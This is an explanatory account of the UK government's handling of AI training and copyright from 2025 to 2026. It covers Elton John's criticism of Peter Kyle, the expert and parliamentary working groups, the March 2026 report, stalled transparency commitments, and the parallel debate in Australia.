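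Hansard's *Thursday 15th May 2025* (2025) records an exchange in the Lords three days before John's interview. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, said that "This House must hold firm" behind Kidron. Fiona Twycross, a peer and government minister, retorted that the government should "hold firm". She was defending the Commons' right to reject Lords amendments that cost money, and did not address the merits of an opt-out in that answer. In the same exchange, the Liberal Democrat Don Foster quoted the US Copyright Office, which had found opt-outs "inconsistent with the basic principle that consent is required".

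### Whether AI companies will ever have to pay

Some commentators defended free training by arguing that Britain can't control what happens abroad. O'Malley, writing in spring 2026, accepted that artists had reason to feel aggrieved but doubted that restrictions would help them, because no British government could persuade America or Japan to stop companies from training there. He was answering creatives generally, and his argument is more persuasive than Clegg's because it doesn't depend on the prediction that an industry would die overnight. But he treated American law as more settled than it was. A US court had ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on published books under fair use, while Thomson Reuters had won an earlier case against a direct competitor.

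A special adviser to Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had gone further before joining the government, saying that whatever one thought AI firms ought to pay creators, the firms "in practice will never legally have to". Kendall replied, according to Complete Music Update, that opinions people held before working for the government "are not the views of the government", but she did not say the remark was wrong.

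The adviser's forecast already looked shaky. According to the same report, some AI start-ups were agreeing to license music because US law could expose them to enormous damages, which frightened their investors. The adviser could claim to be literally right so far, since no court had ordered these start-ups to pay, but they were paying because they thought a court might order them to.

The argument has since moved to Australia. Australia ruled out an exception for AI training in October 2025, but its officials were testing an opt-out a year later, according to leaked slides described in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). *Elton John urges Australia to protect artists from AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a model of this kind. In a recorded message to the Aria music awards on 18 November 2026, John told the Australian government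 not to let AI use any artist's work "without full permission".

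## From the row to the working groups, and what they produced

Four days after Elton John called him "a bit of a moron", Peter Kyle told MPs that he was "now setting up a series of expert working groups" on AI and copyright. Ministers had been planning the groups since at least March 2025, so the insult did not prompt them. It is more plausible that John helped turn the government against the opt-out, although the evidence for that is weak.

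### Three bodies with similar names

Ministers used three channels in 2025 to gather outside views on AI and copyright, and they sometimes mixed up the channels' names.

| Body | Who announced it, and when | Who sat on it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert working groups | Kyle, in the Commons, on 22 May 2025 | Creative organisations, AI companies and academics | Practical solutions on transparency, licensing and technical standards |
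| Ministerial roundtables | Nobody announced them as a series. Chris Bryant and Feryal Clark had chaired some by March 2025, and cabinet ministers chaired others from July | Media and creative organisations, AI developers and academics | Open discussion between the sectors, with a minister in the chair |
| Parliamentary working group | Kyle, by letter, on 6 June 2025, and Bryant in the Commons on 10 June | MPs and peers from several parties | An informal sounding board for ministers |

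Much of the confusion comes from a meeting in London on 16 July 2025, which Kyle chaired with Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. Those represented included the News Media Association, the Alliance for IP, the Publishers Association, Sony Music, the Guardian, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's *Creative and AI sectors kick-off next steps in finding solutions* presented the meeting as the launch of the expert working groups. But in the same press release Nandy called the talks "roundtables", and the groups had not yet settled their terms of reference.

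The government later adopted Nandy's word. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government's December progress report listed three roundtables in July and September, and then one meeting of each of four expert groups in late November and early December. By that count, the groups that Kyle was "now setting up" in May did not meet for another six months. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September, named the four groups in her statement of 15 December, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (UK Parliament, 2025). They were Control and Technical Standards, Information and Transparency, Licensing, and Wider Support for Creatives. The government published terms of reference the same day.

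None of the eight organisations named in July mainly represents artists. The list was incomplete. The creative industries minister, Ian Murray, said in a written answer, *Copyright* (2026), that the working groups had included "some independent creators", but he did not say how many. John had complained on behalf of young artists, so it matters how many members were people like them.

The parliamentary working group had a clumsier start. Kyle proposed it in *Letter from Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP* (2025), which he emailed on the evening of Friday 6 June, two days after the government's fifth defeat in the Lords. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee of select committee chairs, complained in the Commons on 10 June that the emails had gone to an unmonitored inbox. Hansard records that she also objected to the idea itself, because select committees scrutinise what ministers do and ministers should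 not combine that with making policy. Bryant apologised for the emails and said that the new group would not replace any committee.

Kyle apologised in writing on 19 June. He wrote that ministers had failed to discuss the plan with the committee chairs beforehand "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers". He also made clear in the letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), that his own department would run the group, despite its name. Ministers met MPs through the group in October and peers in November.

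### How much John had to do with it

The case for John's influence rests on the timing and on Kyle's speech of 22 May, which thanked him by name along with other artists. In the same debate, Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party referred to the interview, citing John's "reaction on Sunday" as a sign of growing anger. He said the singer felt so dismissed that he was threatening legal action.

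But ministers had promised the groups at least three times before John spoke. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Kyle and Nandy told the chairs of two Commons select committees on 21 March 2025 that officials were "drawing up plans to set up technical working groups" on transparency, technical solutions and standards. They were replying to the committees' joint submission to the consultation. According to Hansard, Bryant told MPs on 7 May that the two secretaries of state would convene groups on technical solutions, developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. Hansard also records that a week later he promised two "working parties", one on transparency and one on technical standards, which would start "the moment that the Bill is out of the way".

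Every subject that Kyle listed on 22 May was therefore already on Bryant's list of 7 May. Kyle added the word "now", whereas Bryant had wanted to wait for the Bill to pass. This made no practical difference, because the first meeting took place in July, after the Bill had passed. Jones told peers on 4 June that convening technical groups was part of "what we have said all along", according to Hansard. The March letter supports her claim, which a minister under pressure might have made anyway.

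John could still have affected how Kyle presented the plan, but he was not the only person pressing Kyle. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis suggested on 22 May that without the persistence of the Lords, Kyle might not have felt the need to set out his alternatives in such detail. Kyle replied, according to Hansard, that he "of course" acknowledged the point, and that he had said many of these things before, "but not in the pointed way that I am doing now". Labour backbenchers repeatedly interrupted him to ask for firmer commitments on transparency. One of them, Sally Jameson, asked him to chair a cross-sector working group shortly before he announced the expert working groups.

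The Lords have the strongest claim to have prompted the parliamentary working group. Kyle said he had been trying to reassure MPs and peers, and Complete Music Update (2025) described that month's concessions as a failed attempt to placate critics.

Peers also shaped the reporting duties in the Act, although not all of the duties began with them. The government had already offered the report and the impact assessment by 7 May. It shortened the deadline and widened the report only after further defeats, and Bryant presented those changes as a response "to their lordships". *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) likewise traces the report to a compromise in Parliament over transparency. John can take some of the credit because he had publicly supported the peers, but they had been defeating the government since January.

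He may have done more to change ministers' minds about the opt-out. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the government's change of direction to a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. John was one of the best known of them, and he first spoke out while the consultation was still open. The government acknowledged that the results partly reflected the large number of replies from creators. John's fame may have prompted some of those replies, though nobody seems to have measured this. If he helped to defeat the opt-out, it was probably through his newspaper statement in January. Kyle was already backing away from the opt-out by the time John insulted him in May.

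### Delay or common ground

Critics suspected from the start that the groups were a way to put off a decision. Wishart said on 22 May that nobody objected to working groups, "but what we want is action now". On 10 June Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, called the parliamentary group "a distraction technique" and accused Bryant of delaying.

The previous Conservative government had also brought AI companies and the creative industries together, and those talks had failed. When Dinenage mentioned this precedent, Kyle called out that the Conservatives had cancelled the group. Dinenage said that the AI companies had walked away, and later said that such talks collapse "because the status quo suits rogue developers". I think this is the best argument against relying on talks.

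If talks about licences continue for another year, a songwriter who wants to be paid loses a year's fees, while the delay does little harm to a developer that has already copied what it needs.

In November 2025, Kendall described her approach as "resetting the discussion". Kyle had used similar language in July, when he spoke of a chance to "reset and refocus". Kidron welcomed Kendall's tone but said that the government had "lost the trust of the entire creative community", according to Complete Music Update. She also suggested that Kendall could, without legislation or further talks, refuse public-sector contracts to AI companies that would not commit to basic copyright and transparency obligations.

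Ministers gave their fullest defence of the groups on 13 January 2026, when Kendall and Nandy appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, though neither mentioned John. In the committee's transcript, *AI and copyright* (2026), Nandy said that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model, the opt-out model". She said ministers had learned this from the consultation, and Kendall added that many AI companies had also disliked the opt-out.

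Nandy told the peers that the working groups had replaced "two very antagonistic poles" with "a broad consensus forming in the middle". She said both sides wanted clarity and broadly agreed that companies should negotiate their own licences while the government dealt with matters such as transparency. Everyone, she said, accepted the need for "transparent processes, underpinned by legislation", especially for crawlers. Participants had also asked for three technical tools to be used together: metadata, watermarking and neural fingerprinting, which recognises a work from its content.

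This was some progress, but Nandy probably overstated it. Each expert group had met only once by then. The agreement she described was mostly about who should do what, and it left open whether a developer must ask permission before training on a song. Kendall told the same hearing that many AI companies, particularly the larger ones, opposed transparency duties they considered onerous, which is hard to reconcile with universal support for legislation. Nandy also said the technical tools for transparency were inadequate. Jim Knight, a Labour member of the committee, replied that a witness from the internet company Cloudflare had told them detailed disclosure was not technically complicated.

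The talks were more useful in exposing problems with the opt-out. Bryant had hoped that better tools would reconcile the two sides. He predicted on 7 May 2025 that, with the right technology, "opt-out will look remarkably like opt-in", because owners could reserve their rights everywhere with very little effort. Oliver Ilott, the senior official on AI in Kendall's department, told the Lords committee that if opting out became extremely easy, everyone might do it, and developers would lose the access to material that the exception was meant to give them. If it stayed difficult, he said, the burden would fall on small creators.

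In another of Ilott's examples, a blogger reviews a novel and quotes a paragraph from it. Nothing in the blog's code marks that paragraph as the novelist's, so a crawler cannot connect it with an opt-out she has registered elsewhere. Nandy concluded that the government did not "have a workable opt-out proposal on the table".

Nandy also described a separate project, the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where AI companies could license digitised cultural material. Its 12-month pilot was due to begin that month. She argued that it could help smaller creators, who are at a disadvantage when the courts settle disputes. That would partly answer John's complaint, but her officials described the pilot as research, and it would focus first on material held by public bodies.

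### The March 2026 report and after

The government published its report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. Kendall and Nandy wrote to the Commons culture committee the same day to say they no longer preferred the opt-out, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026).

The Act required ministers to "consider and make proposals" on subjects including technical standards, as Hogan Lovells explains. They mostly proposed further work, including on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness), the labelling of AI-generated content, creators' control over their work, and support for independent creators. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) lists transparency, technical standards and the role of licensing among the issues left unresolved. Critics who had predicted delay could fairly say they had been right,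 but the government had formally dropped its preference for the policy that most alarmed artists.

The Lords committee had asked the government to rule out a broad exception, as Australia had done. In its reply of 15 May 2026, the government repeated that it had no preferred option but, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted, did not rule out such an exception. It restated the existing rule on licences and promised a consultation on digital replicas that summer, an interim report on labelling in the autumn, and a review of creators' control, with no date given. It also planned another working group to explore whether the government had any role in supporting smaller creators.

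Ministers meanwhile became less definite about legislating for transparency. In January Knight asked whether disclosure would be mandatory. Nandy answered that the government had given "a commitment that we will legislate for that", and also said that the working groups agreed on the need for legislation. In August the government had to respond to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had gathered more than 10,000 signatures for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government said its review would inform "whether there is an appropriate role for government", and that it would consider a statutory duty as part of that work.

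By then it was also hard to tell who was in charge. The petition response came from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, who had become the first cabinet-level AI minister in July, worked from the Cabinet Office (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). Murray, the creative industries minister, was at the renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

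Dinenage wrote to Murray on 13 October 2026 to ask which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation on digital replicas would begin, since it had not started by the end of the summer, and whether the labelling report would still appear that autumn. She wanted a publication date for the review of creators' control, and asked what the government was doing to help smaller creators license their work collectively. She requested answers by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December.
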